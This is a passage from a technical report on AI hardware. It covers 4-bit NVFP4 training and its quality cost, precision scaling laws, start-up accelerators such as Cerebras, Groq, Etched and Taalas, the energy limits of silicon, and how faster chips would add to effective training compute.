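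1. The GPU makes 4-bit copies of the weights and of each layer's inputs, multiplies them, and adds up the products in FP32.
2. It works backwards through the network to calculate the gradients, which give the change in the model's error for a small change in each weight. This takes two more 4-bit matrix products per layer.
3. It adjusts the FP32 master copy and makes new 4-bit copies for the next step.

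Ordinary rounding would distort the gradients. If a gradient is 0.13 after scaling, for example, it would be rounded to 0, the nearest FP4 value, at every step, and the weight would never change. Stochastic rounding instead picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, with the nearer one more likely. It rounds 0.13 to 0.5 with a probability of 26% and to 0 otherwise, so the average over many steps is 0.13. NVIDIA found this essential for gradients but harmful in the forward pass, where it only makes the individual errors larger.

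The recipe spreads very large values over their neighbours with a Hadamard transform, which adds and subtracts the numbers in fixed combinations. With four numbers, it turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). If the GPU transforms both sides of a product in the same way, the result stays the same. For example, (8, 0, 0, 0) times (1, 2, 3, 4) is 8. The transform turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (5, −1, −2, 0), and 4×5 − 4×1 − 4×2 + 4×0 is also 8. Before the transform, the recipe flips some signs at random, in case the large values form a pattern that the transform would concentrate instead of spreading.

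The forward pass scales weights in groups along rows and the backward pass in groups along columns, so the same weight could round to two different values. Nvidia's recipe avoids this by giving each 16×16 square of weights a single scale factor.

Some layers need more than 4 bits. When Nvidia's researchers put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning that the error rose instead of falling. The final layers caused most of the problem. The researchers recommend keeping about 15% of the linear layers in higher precision, along with the attention calculations and several smaller steps.

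These exceptions limit the speedup. FP4 has four times the peak speed of BF16 on Nvidia's GB200 and six times on the GB300. If 15% of the matrix work stays in BF16, all the matrix work together runs 1/(0.15 + 0.85/4) = 2.8 times faster on the GB200 and 3.4 times faster on the GB300. The GB300's ratio of FP4 to BF16 speed is 50% higher than the GB200's, but its speedup is only 24% higher.

### How much quality 4-bit training costs

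Nvidia's researchers tested the recipe by training a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. For most of the run, the 4-bit model's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's, but the gap widened to just over 1.5% by the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was slightly better at mathematics and almost three points worse at coding, which Nvidia suspects was partly noise.

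A gap of 1.5% sounds negligible, but small reductions in loss take a lot of training. In another of the paper's experiments, with an 8-billion-weight model and a trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5% above BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5% above it with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to catch up with NVFP4. One percentage point of loss was therefore worth about 36% more training. Applying this rate to Nvidia's published training runs gives:

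| Model | Training tokens | Compared with | Loss gap | Rough equivalent in extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion weights (2025) | 10 trillion | FP8 | just over 1.5% | 60% |
| 8 billion weights (2026 recipe) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% | 45% |
| 30 billion weights, 3 billion active per token (2026 recipe) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% | 28% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion weights, 55 billion active (2026) | 20 trillion | short BF16 runs | under 0.4% | 13% |

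The last column is only a rough guide, because the exchange rate comes from a single model. Using a somewhat larger model might also make up the loss with less compute than adding tokens.

The two middle rows come from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), which combined the best parts of several recipes. Among other changes, the new recipe went back to small blocks for the weights and used the better of two possible scale factors for each block. On the same two models, it reduced the gap by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points compared with Nvidia's 2025 recipe. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) also reports that handling very large values better reduced the gap from 0.94% to 0.59%.

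But the improved recipe still needed some layers in higher precision. When Agrusa and colleagues kept none, the 8-billion-weight model diverged after 300 billion tokens. They also found that weaker recipes often looked better at first and that the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests of new 4-bit methods deserve some suspicion.

The largest model has the smallest gap, but also the weakest comparison. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes copying the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and training each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion, but no complete second training run in BF16. This measures how much a model recovers after a switch to higher precision, which may be less than it would have gained from BF16 throughout. The gap shrank to 0.03% for the last copy, but training had begun to diverge in both formats by then, so that figure is weak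 evidence about quality. Since BF16 didn't stop the divergence, 4-bit arithmetic was probably not its main cause.

Loss can also understate the damage from lower precision. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small transformers on invented biographies, each appearing between 1 and 256 times. To learn a fact as well as a BF16 model, a 4-bit NVFP4 model needed 1.32 times as many appearances of it, although its loss was only about 0.5% higher. When the biographies were mixed into ordinary web text, it needed 1.52 times as many, and its loss was about 2% higher. Even at equal loss, the NVFP4 models needed about 1.2 times as many appearances as the BF16 models.

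Such facts barely affect average loss because each makes up so little of the text. Lu and Zhang also tried a version of Nvidia's recipe, which closed 60% of the loss gap but only 42% of the gap in learning facts. Their main models had only about 40 million weights, and they simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on a gaming GPU, so the effect may differ at full scale. If it persists, 4-bit training would harm models that need to know a lot about obscure subjects more than it harms others.

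Companies have adopted 4 bits more readily for running models than for training them. DeepSeek released the base version of its largest V4 model, with 1.6 trillion weights, in a mixed FP8 format and the finished version in a mix of FP4 and FP8. According to LMSYS (2026), the finished version uses FP4 only for its expert sub-networks, which makes the model more efficient to serve. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a 4-bit version of a finished model kept a median of 99.62% of its BF16 accuracy across 36 benchmarks. The 4-bit version ran 2.43 times as fast as the BF16 version, well below the fourfold difference in peak speed between the two formats on the GB200.

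### What precision scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits to such a law. They fitted it to 465 training runs and checked it on models with up to 1.7 billion weights:

loss = A/N_eff^α + B/D^β + E

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, E, α and β are constants. N_eff is the effective number of weights, which is lower than the true number N when the model trains in few bits:

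N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

P is the number of bits, and γ describes how sensitive the model is to rounding. The term is cubed because rounding affects three kinds of values (the weights, the values passed between layers and the values stored for attention), and each reduces the effective size by its own factor. So a model trained in low precision performs like a smaller model in high precision.

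But low-precision arithmetic is also cheaper, so a company can train a larger model for the same money. Kumar and colleagues assume that cost is proportional to the number of bits. The table applies their law with γ = 4, a value chosen for this report because it roughly reproduces their conclusions.

| Bits | Effective size as a share of true size | True size affordable at equal cost | Effective size at equal cost |
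|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 65% | 2 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 25% | 4 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 6% | 8 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1% | 16 | 0.17 |

Going from 16 to 8 bits increases the effective size by more than a third within the same budget. Dropping further to 4 bits loses most of that gain, because the model needs four times as many weights to make up for the rounding. The best precision in this example is 7.6 bits, and Kumar and colleagues put it at 7 to 8. In their law, the best precision doesn't depend on the budget, because the numbers of weights and tokens don't affect the last column.

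This limit is less fixed than it seems, because γ depends on how the model is trained. Kumar and colleagues fitted their law using integer formats, and they rounded numbers only in the forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that results at low precision deviated considerably from the law, and added the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits and the block size to the formula. *QuEST* (2025) used a better training method, which lowered the best precision to about 4 bits. In its experiments, 4 bits did slightly better than 3 and consistently better than all higher precisions.

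Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* that some of the error from rounding never goes away, whereas earlier laws imply that a company can always make up for it with a larger model or more data. They illustrate this with a model that has a single weight. The ideal value is 0.25, but the model can use only whole numbers, so the best it can do is 0. When the weight is 0, training pushes the master copy upwards, because 0.25 would be better. Once the copy reaches 0.5, it rounds to 1, which is much worse, and training pushes it back down. The rounded weight repeats 1, 0, 0, 0 forever. Its average loss is 0.19, three times the 0.06 it would have if it stayed at 0, and more training doesn't help.

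A company with a small budget can ignore this error, because the loss from having too few weights and too little data is much larger. With a large budget those losses shrink but the error stays constant, so higher precision becomes worthwhile. If 4-bit training is three times as fast as BF16 and 8-bit training is 1.8 times as fast, the law predicts that 8 bits works better than 4 for the forward pass from about 10²⁰ operations, and for the backward pass as well from about 5 × 10²².

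Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, 130 times the higher threshold. By this law, Nvidia should have trained it in 8 bits. The law predicts small models better than its predecessors do, with up to 11 times less squared error. But the largest training run it is based on took only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, so applying it to large models is a long extrapolation. If the error from low precision were constant, it should make up a growing share of the loss as models improve. Nvidia found a smaller gap on Ultra than on its smaller models, though with the weaker comparison described above.

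### Training with fewer than 4 bits

*QuEST* reports stable training even with 1-bit weights and 1-bit inputs, but the model loses more quality than the more efficient arithmetic makes up for.

Many researchers instead reduce the precision of only the weights, often to the three values −1, 0 and 1, or about 1.58 bits per weight. *FairyFuse* (2026) explains that each multiplication then becomes an addition, a subtraction or no operation, and cites earlier work in which such ternary models matched FP16 quality. By 2026 some ternary models were fairly large, such as Maple, a 20-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepGrove listed in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026).

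Ternary weights make a finished model smaller and cheaper to run, but so far they do little to reduce the cost of training. Current GPUs need both inputs of a matrix product in the same precision, as Kumar and colleagues point out, so a model with ternary weights and 16-bit inputs trains at 16-bit speed. The best training schedule may also limit the savings. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) cites a comparison of 1-bit to 4-bit training in which the best approach was to use full precision for about 90% of the training budget and switch to few bits only at the end. Even if the last 10% took no time, training would be only 1.11 times as fast.

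### How much speed is left to gain

A rough estimate can start from a run in FP8, which NVIDIA describes as widely adopted. The estimate assumes that 70% of the run's time goes into matrix products that could use fewer bits, and that each halving of the bit width doubles their speed. The other 30% goes into communication, memory-bound steps and layers that need higher precision, and that time stays the same.

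| Precision | Time for the same number of training steps | Speedup over the row above | Speedup over 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 100 | | 1 |
| 4 bits | 65 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2 bits | 47.5 | 1.37 | 2.1 |
| 1 bit | 38.8 | 1.23 | 2.6 |

These figures leave out the loss of quality. If 4-bit training needs 13–28% more tokens, as in the two best results above, its speedup falls from 1.54 times to between 1.2 and 1.36 times. On a chip like the GB300, whose 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed, the same calculation gives 1.5 to 1.7 times. The remaining gain from 4-bit training is probably between 1.2 and 1.7 times. AI chips improve by 36% a year within a fixed format, so this gain equals 7 to 21 months of ordinary progress.

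Moving from 4 bits to 2 would add at most another factor of 1.37, and an increase in loss of about one percentage point would cancel that gain. Training in 1 bit without any drop in quality would give a factor of 2.6 over FP8, or about three years of progress.

Better methods could raise the estimate. NVIDIA found that switching to BF16 near the end of training removes much of the loss gap, while most of the run still benefits from 4-bit speed. Kim and colleagues found that rounding in the backward pass, which accounts for two-thirds of the operations, does less harm than rounding in the forward pass, so designers might go below 4 bits there first. Formats can also improve without using fewer bits, as NVFP4's advantage over MXFP4 shows. If engineers also sped up the other 30% of the work as much as the matrix products, 1-bit training could be at most 8 times as fast as FP8, instead of 2.6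 times.

Even that larger gain would happen only once, because a number that can take two different values needs at least one bit. Compression can bring the average below one bit if most of the weights are zero, but the chip still has to process the nonzero ones. Scale factors also take up a growing share of the memory as the numbers shrink. With NVFP4's blocks, 4-bit, 2-bit and 1-bit numbers take 4.5, 2.5 and 1.5 bits including scale factors, so going from 4 bits to 1 reduces memory traffic threefold rather than fourfold. Smaller blocks would reduce the rounding error but add to this overhead.

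TPUs and GPUs can both use these gains. A specialised chip built only for ternary weights could leave out the multipliers, but this would probably save little because FP4 multipliers are already tiny. Nvidia could also add ternary circuits to its tensor cores, as it did with 8-bit and 4-bit ones.

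## What start-up chips and unconventional hardware have shown

Start-up chips generate text for a single user several times faster than GPUs, and outside testers have confirmed some of these speeds. There is much less evidence that they speed up training, and several of them can't train a model at all. Each design gains speed or efficiency by giving something up:

| Design | Example | What it gives up | Use |
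|---|---|---|---|
| Model held in on-chip memory | Cerebras, Groq | memory capacity | mainly inference |
| Chip for one model architecture | Etched | other kinds of network | inference |
| Weights fixed in the circuit | Taalas | the ability to change the model | inference |
| Noisy circuits | Extropic | exact results and dense connections | inference |

### Cerebras and Groq: the model in on-chip memory

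When a GPU writes text for one user, it has to read all the model's weights for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, takes up 16 gigabytes in 16 bits. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most 3,350/16 = 209 tokens per second. (It can beat this limit by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one pass.)

Cerebras avoids the limit by making one chip from a whole silicon wafer. According to Willison (2024), in *Cerebras Inference*, the third version of the chip, the WSE-3, is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Each core is next to its own share of that memory, so the weights hardly have to move.

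Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, tested the chip in 2024. According to TechPowerUp, the firm measured over 1,800 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same quality as the 16-bit original. That speed is almost nine times the H100's limit.

The gain takes a lot of silicon. Llama 3.1 70B fills 140 gigabytes, so Cerebras needs at least four wafers to hold it, with a combined area of about 230 H100s. Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras running the model at 446 tokens per second. Eight H100s reading their memories in parallel could reach at most 191 without speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. Cerebras was therefore at least 2.3 times as fast, but it used about 28 times the chip area, not counting the GPUs' separate memory chips.

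Small memory also limits how many users a chip can serve at once, because a language model stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 needs 0.54 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes for one of 128,000. After storing the weights, a wafer has 28 gigabytes left, enough for 52 short conversations or a single long one. GPUs with the same total chip area would have about 100 times as much memory.

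Cerebras's on-chip memory has barely grown, from 40 gigabytes on its second wafer in 2021 to 44 on the WSE-3 in 2024, even though the company moved to a newer manufacturing process. Newer processes shrink on-chip memory cells much less than other circuits. Открытые системы's *Cerebras ускоряет ИИ-вычисления с помощью процессоров размером с кремниевую пластину* (2026) lists almost 44 gigabytes and up to 900,000 cores for the wafer in the new CS-4 system, the same as in 2024. The German title of Schilling's *Cerebras CS-4* calls it a WSE-3 "on steroids". Putting the model in on-chip memory produced a large gain once, but the wafer's capacity has grown far too slowly to produce another like it.

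Cerebras's product is still a commercial success. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reported a 17% rise in the company's share price in November. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a joint system in which Nvidia's GB300 GPUs process the prompts and Cerebras's CS-3 machines generate the answers.

This division of labour is evidence against the idea that on-chip memory will speed up training. Arithmetic is the bottleneck in reading a prompt, as it is in training, according to Peake, and the two companies gave prompt reading to the GPU. Cerebras systems can also train models, and *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) describes the second wafer as a possible replacement for GPU clusters in both training and inference. But the wafer's advertised peak speed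 assumes sparsity, according to Patel and Singh, so it isn't comparable with the dense speeds of GPUs.

Groq also keeps weights in on-chip memory, but on many ordinary-sized chips. Its software sets in advance what each part of each chip will do in every clock cycle, so the chips don't need caches or schedulers. The first version of the chip had only 230 megabytes of memory, so a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights needed more than 300 chips.

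In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion for Groq's technology. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia-Groq US$20 billion acquisition* (2026) describes the deal as a non-exclusive licence and the hiring of key staff, including Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. By August 2026, Nvidia had its own version, the Groq 3 LPX, in full production, with up to 256 of the chips working alongside its Vera Rubin GPUs. Wheatley's *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, with 100,000 tokens of context. Nvidia says this makes the system four times as responsive as its rivals. The first customer is the cloud company Nebius, which planned to install it later that year, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA)’s $20 Billion Groq Bet Goes Live This Year*.

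Dally predicted that GPUs would adopt whatever works in accelerators. Nvidia did adopt Groq's idea of large on-chip memory, but in a separate chip next to the GPU. A GPU can't simply add this feature, because the memory takes up area that the GPU needs for arithmetic. Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, reports that after the deal Groq plans to install Nvidia's racks, and that the engineers accuse the board of keeping billions from other shareholders.

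### Etched: a chip for one architecture

Etched, founded in 2022, bet that the transformer would remain the standard design for language models. In 2024 it claimed that a server with eight of its chips would process over 500,000 tokens per second on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. It put the figure for eight H100s at 23,000, so the claimed gain was about 22-fold. Both figures were for inference with 8-bit numbers and many users at once.

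Each token takes 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations, so Etched's claim of 500,000 tokens per second requires 70 petaFLOP/s, or 8,750 teraFLOP/s from each of the eight chips. That is 4.4 times the H100's 8-bit peak. The remaining factor of five in the claimed speedup would have to come from higher utilisation, because the H100s in the comparison ran at only 20% of their peak. Etched would need a chip that runs constantly at a peak of 8,750 teraFLOP/s, or one with a higher peak.

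Dropping support for other kinds of network doesn't obviously free enough resources for that. Tensor cores already do nearly all the arithmetic in a data-centre GPU, and removing their remaining overhead would improve energy efficiency by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. By 2026, Etched was emphasising different advantages. According to *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026), it runs its chips at low voltage and lets all the chips in a cluster share one pool of memory. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts, for example, would roughly halve the energy per operation, but the chip would run more slowly, as Nvidia's low-voltage test chip did.

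Etched delivered its first rack in July 2026, to the trading firm Jane Street, and says it has contracts worth over $1 billion. Jane Street also led Etched's latest funding round, so its order is weaker evidence of performance than an independent benchmark. *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the chips as built only for inference, so they won't directly affect training costs.

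### Taalas: a chip for one model

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds a model's weights permanently into its chip's wiring, so the chip never loads them from memory. The company's first product, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls it a technology demonstrator.

The speeds below are for one user on that model. The Cerebras and Groq figures come from Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, and the Nvidia figure follows from the 48-fold advantage reported in Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026).

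| Chip | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 |
| Cerebras | about 2,000 |
| Groq, before the Nvidia deal | about 600 |
| Nvidia GPU | about 350 |

Taalas also says that its system costs one-twentieth as much to build as the best alternative and uses a tenth of the power. Taalas did its own measurements of the B200, one of the Nvidia chips in its comparison. The HC1's speed is real, since anyone can try the chip in a public demonstration, but the comparison overstates its advantage in two ways.

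The first concerns quality. The HC1 stores its weights in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, and Kaitchup, who has worked for Taalas as a contractor, says this clearly makes the model worse. The Cerebras results, by contrast, were for a model running at full 16-bit precision.

The number of users matters even more, because a GPU wastes most of its capacity on a single user. Suppose each user's conversation has 1,500 tokens. An H100 could then hold the 16-bit model and about 325 conversations in its 80 gigabytes. It can read its whole memory 42 times per second, so its upper limit is about 325 × 42 ≈ 13,600 tokens per second in total. If the HC1 serves one user at a time, the two chips produce similar amounts of text. The HC1 draws about 200 watts and the H100 up to 700, so the HC1 would generate about four times as much text per joule. That is a good result, but far from 48-fold. (The HC1 would do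 better if it can work on several users' tokens at different layers at once.)

The HC1 can't be used to train models because its weights are fixed. A customer can add a small set of adjustable weights, but any larger change requires a new chip. Bigger models also need many chips. DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, so at 8 billion weights per chip it would need 200 chips, each with different wiring.

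AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas and expected to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter. Taalas's design makes sense for a model that a company will run unchanged for years on a huge scale, but so far companies have replaced their leading models every few months.

### Extropic and optical chips: giving up exact digital arithmetic

Extropic, another start-up, lets its bits flip at random, whereas digital circuits use energy to keep every bit exactly right. The basic unit of its Z1 chip is the pbit, a circuit that switches between 0 and 1 and spends an adjustable share of its time in each state. A pbit that is 1 70% of the time represents the number 0.7, which the system reads by averaging many samples.

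Precision takes many samples in such a system. After 100 independent samples of that pbit, the average is typically off by 0.046. Reducing the error to 0.0046 takes 10,000 samples, so each extra decimal digit requires 100 times as many. This is tolerable only because neural networks can work with very rough numbers.

Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) introduces transformer-like models for the Z1 chip and claims over 100 times the energy efficiency of an H100 in inference. The models have 4-bit weights, and each output depends on only four inputs, compared with thousands in an ordinary language model. A second, conventional chip does the operations that the Z1 can't. The energy figures are estimates, not measurements of a working system.

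An H100's tensor cores suit dense matrices, so the GPU would waste most of its capacity on such a sparse model. It is more useful to compare the best models that each chip can run on the same amount of energy. Extropic has published its training recipe and the weights of one of its larger models, so outsiders can at least test how much the sparse connections reduce quality.

Optical chips multiply by dimming light. An input sets the brightness of a beam, a weight determines how much of the light gets through, and a detector adds up the light from several beams. Analogue electrical chips use the same principle, with voltages as inputs and the conductance of a component as the weight. In both cases the multiplication takes very little energy, but the chip has to convert digital numbers into light or voltages and convert the results back.

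Larger arrays need fewer conversions per multiplication. An array with n inputs and n outputs does n² multiplications with only 2n conversions, so at n = 64 there is one conversion for every 32 multiplications. But each extra bit of precision can quadruple the energy of a conversion when random noise limits precision. In 2025, Lightmatter, a start-up that makes optical chips, described in *Nature* a processor that ran image-recognition and language networks. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt, compared with the H100's peak of 1.4 trillion per watt. The experiment showed that optical hardware can run real networks accurately, but not that it saves energy. Patel and Singh conclude that optical chips aren't ready for production at the scale of the leading models.

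### Why good designs arrive late

A new chip competes with the GPUs on sale when it reaches customers, not with those its designers had in mind. If GPUs keep improving at Nvidia's past rate of 54% a year, a design that is five times as fast as the best GPU at the start of the project loses its lead quickly:

| Years from first design to sale | Improvement in GPUs meanwhile | What remains of a fivefold lead |
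|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 3 | 3.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 5.6 times | 0.9 times |

Etched took about four years from its founding to its first delivery. For its 2024 claim to be true, each chip had to reach at least 8,750 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, twice what Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs could do. By the time Etched delivered a rack, Nvidia was about to ship Rubin, which SemiAnalysis estimates can reach around 16,000 teraFLOP/s.

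OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, shows that a newcomer can be much faster. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, report that OpenAI took about 16 months to go from hiring the first engineers to sending the finished design to the factory. The chip beat Nvidia's Blackwell in performance per watt at almost every setting, and generated over 700 tokens per second for a single user of the large model DeepSeek R1. OpenAI supplied the numbers, but SemiAnalysis staff watched some of the runs in the lab.

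Even Jalapeño was late, since OpenAI had only engineering samples in August 2026, when Nvidia was starting to ship Vera Rubin systems. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin the fair comparison because both chips use the same new generation of memory, and they put Vera Rubin at 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the Blackwell-based GB200. So a lead over Blackwell doesn't show that Jalapeño will be ahead when customers can use it.

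Tesla had the same problem with a training chip. In 2021 it presented the D1, designed for its Dojo supercomputer. The D1's peak of 362 teraFLOP/s in BF16 was 16% above that of Nvidia's A100, but seven months later Nvidia announced the H100, with 990 teraFLOP/s. Tesla began producing Dojo systems only in 2023 and disbanded the team in 2025. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in early 2026 that work on a third version would resume.

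Models also change during the wait. The British start-up Graphcore designed its chips to keep data in on-chip memory, and its second chip, from 2020, had 900 megabytes of it. That was plenty for the image-recognition networks of the time. In a 2021 round of MLPerf Training, 16 of the chips trained one such network about as fast as eight A100s. But OpenAI had already introduced GPT-3, whose weights take up 350 gigabytes, enough to fill the on-chip memory of almost 400 Graphcore chips. The chips could use external memory, but it was far slower than a GPU's. Investors valued Graphcore at $2.8 billion in 2020, and the Japanese company SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for a fraction of that. Weak software and few customers probably hurt Graphcore as much as the shift to large language models.

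Taalas faces this risk most directly. The model in its February 2026 chip dates from July 2024, 19 months earlier (Willison, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, 2026). Taalas says later models will take only two months, because it can reuse most of the chip and change only some of the wiring.

AI tools may shorten design times for everyone. Dally said in 2026 that moving Nvidia's library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight. Newcomers have more to gain from faster design than Nvidia, which already releases new chips roughly every year. In the table above, cutting a project from three years to one would more than double the lead that remains. That would still be a one-time gain unless newcomers also found new fivefold improvements.

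### How far silicon is from its physical limits

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule ordinary silicon could ever perform. CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in almost all digital chips, including GPUs and TPUs. Their estimate adds two costs for each 4-bit operation:

energy = (energy per switch × transistors switched) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires charged × voltage²)

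The first part starts from Landauer's principle, a law of physics under which erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules as heat. A transistor needs 10 to several hundred times as much to work reliably. The second part is the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors. Nobody knows the best achievable values, so Ho and colleagues use wide ranges:

| Quantity | Range |
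|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

At the geometric mean of each range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which allows 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues sampled many random combinations of values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. They assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the 16-bit limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so efficiency could improve by a factor of about 207.

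One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000. The room for improvement also depends on precision. Nvidia's newer B200 does 2.25 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves a factor of 130, and about 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, which leaves a factor of 470. The factor is larger at 4 bits because the estimate is based on 4-bit arithmetic being 16 times as efficient as 16-bit arithmetic, but on the B200 it is only about four times as efficient.

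The estimate also leaves out external memory. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from it takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 4-bit weight takes about 20. If the chip uses each weight 4,096 times, as in a large training batch, memory alone takes 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, 11 times the estimated minimum for arithmetic and wiring. Chips can't come close to that minimum unless reading memory takes less energy or they reuse data more.

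Only part of the remaining factor could favour specialised chips. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is about ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare multiplier needs, so removing all the overhead might give a factor of up to ten. The other factor of about 20 would have to come from better transistors, shorter wires and lower voltages, which would help GPUs just as much.

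Ho and colleagues' estimate of the limit excludes analogue and optical computing, designs that compute inside the memory, and reversible computing, which recovers most of the energy stored in a circuit instead of releasing it as heat. Such hardware could in principle exceed the limit, but Lightmatter's optical processor was still less efficient than an H100.

Higher efficiency would also cut costs by much less than a factor of 207. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, a tenth of its 2023 price of $30,000. If chip prices stayed the same, even free electricity would reduce the combined cost of chip and electricity by only 9%. Efficiency matters more where a data centre can't get enough power.

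Progress can be slow even when the limit is far away. An improvement of 207 times would take 22 years at 28% a year, the rate for Nvidia's speed per watt since 2017, but 109 years at 5%. Chips were even further from the limit around 2000, yet their energy efficiency went from doubling every 1.5 years to doubling every 2.7. In the industry's 2022 roadmap, the voltage falls only from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts by 2037, the spacing of transistors falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres, and the capacitance of the wires doesn't improve. By the formula above, these changes would reduce the energy needed to charge each wire by a factor of 1.7 in 15 years, or less than 4% a year.

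## How much specialised hardware could add to effective training compute

The amount of computation used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, mostly because developers spend more money. A chip ten times as fast as today's GPUs would therefore be equivalent to at most 17 months of growth at that rate. The gain falls to somewhere between three and ten months after accounting for the training work that the chip would not speed up and for the rest of the cluster.

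### From chip speed to effective compute

The compute of a training run is a product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

For example, 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of 990 teraFLOP/s, perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Guidelines for the EU's AI Act use the same formula. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models trained on Nvidia's B200s, uses it to calculate that the chips would have performed 7.12 × 10²³ operations in training the large model if they had always run at their peak. At 40% utilisation, they would have performed 2.8 × 10²³.

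Effective training compute also counts improvements in algorithms. If a model today needs only a ninth of the operations that an equally good model needed in some base year, the 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations above are equivalent to 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations with the base year's algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this calculation for OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. Raw training compute rose about 10,000-fold between them, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year for four years, a gain of about 80-fold. Effective compute therefore rose roughly 800,000-fold.

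Since all these quantities multiply, doubling the speed of the chips has the same effect as buying twice as many of them.

### Where the growth has come from

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same rate and calculates that, if it continued until 2030, developers could train the largest models with about 3,000 times today's compute.

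A separate analysis by Epoch AI splits the growth since 2018 into its physical parts:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Rough share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | a quarter |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | two-fifths |
| Length of the training run | 1.53 times | a third |

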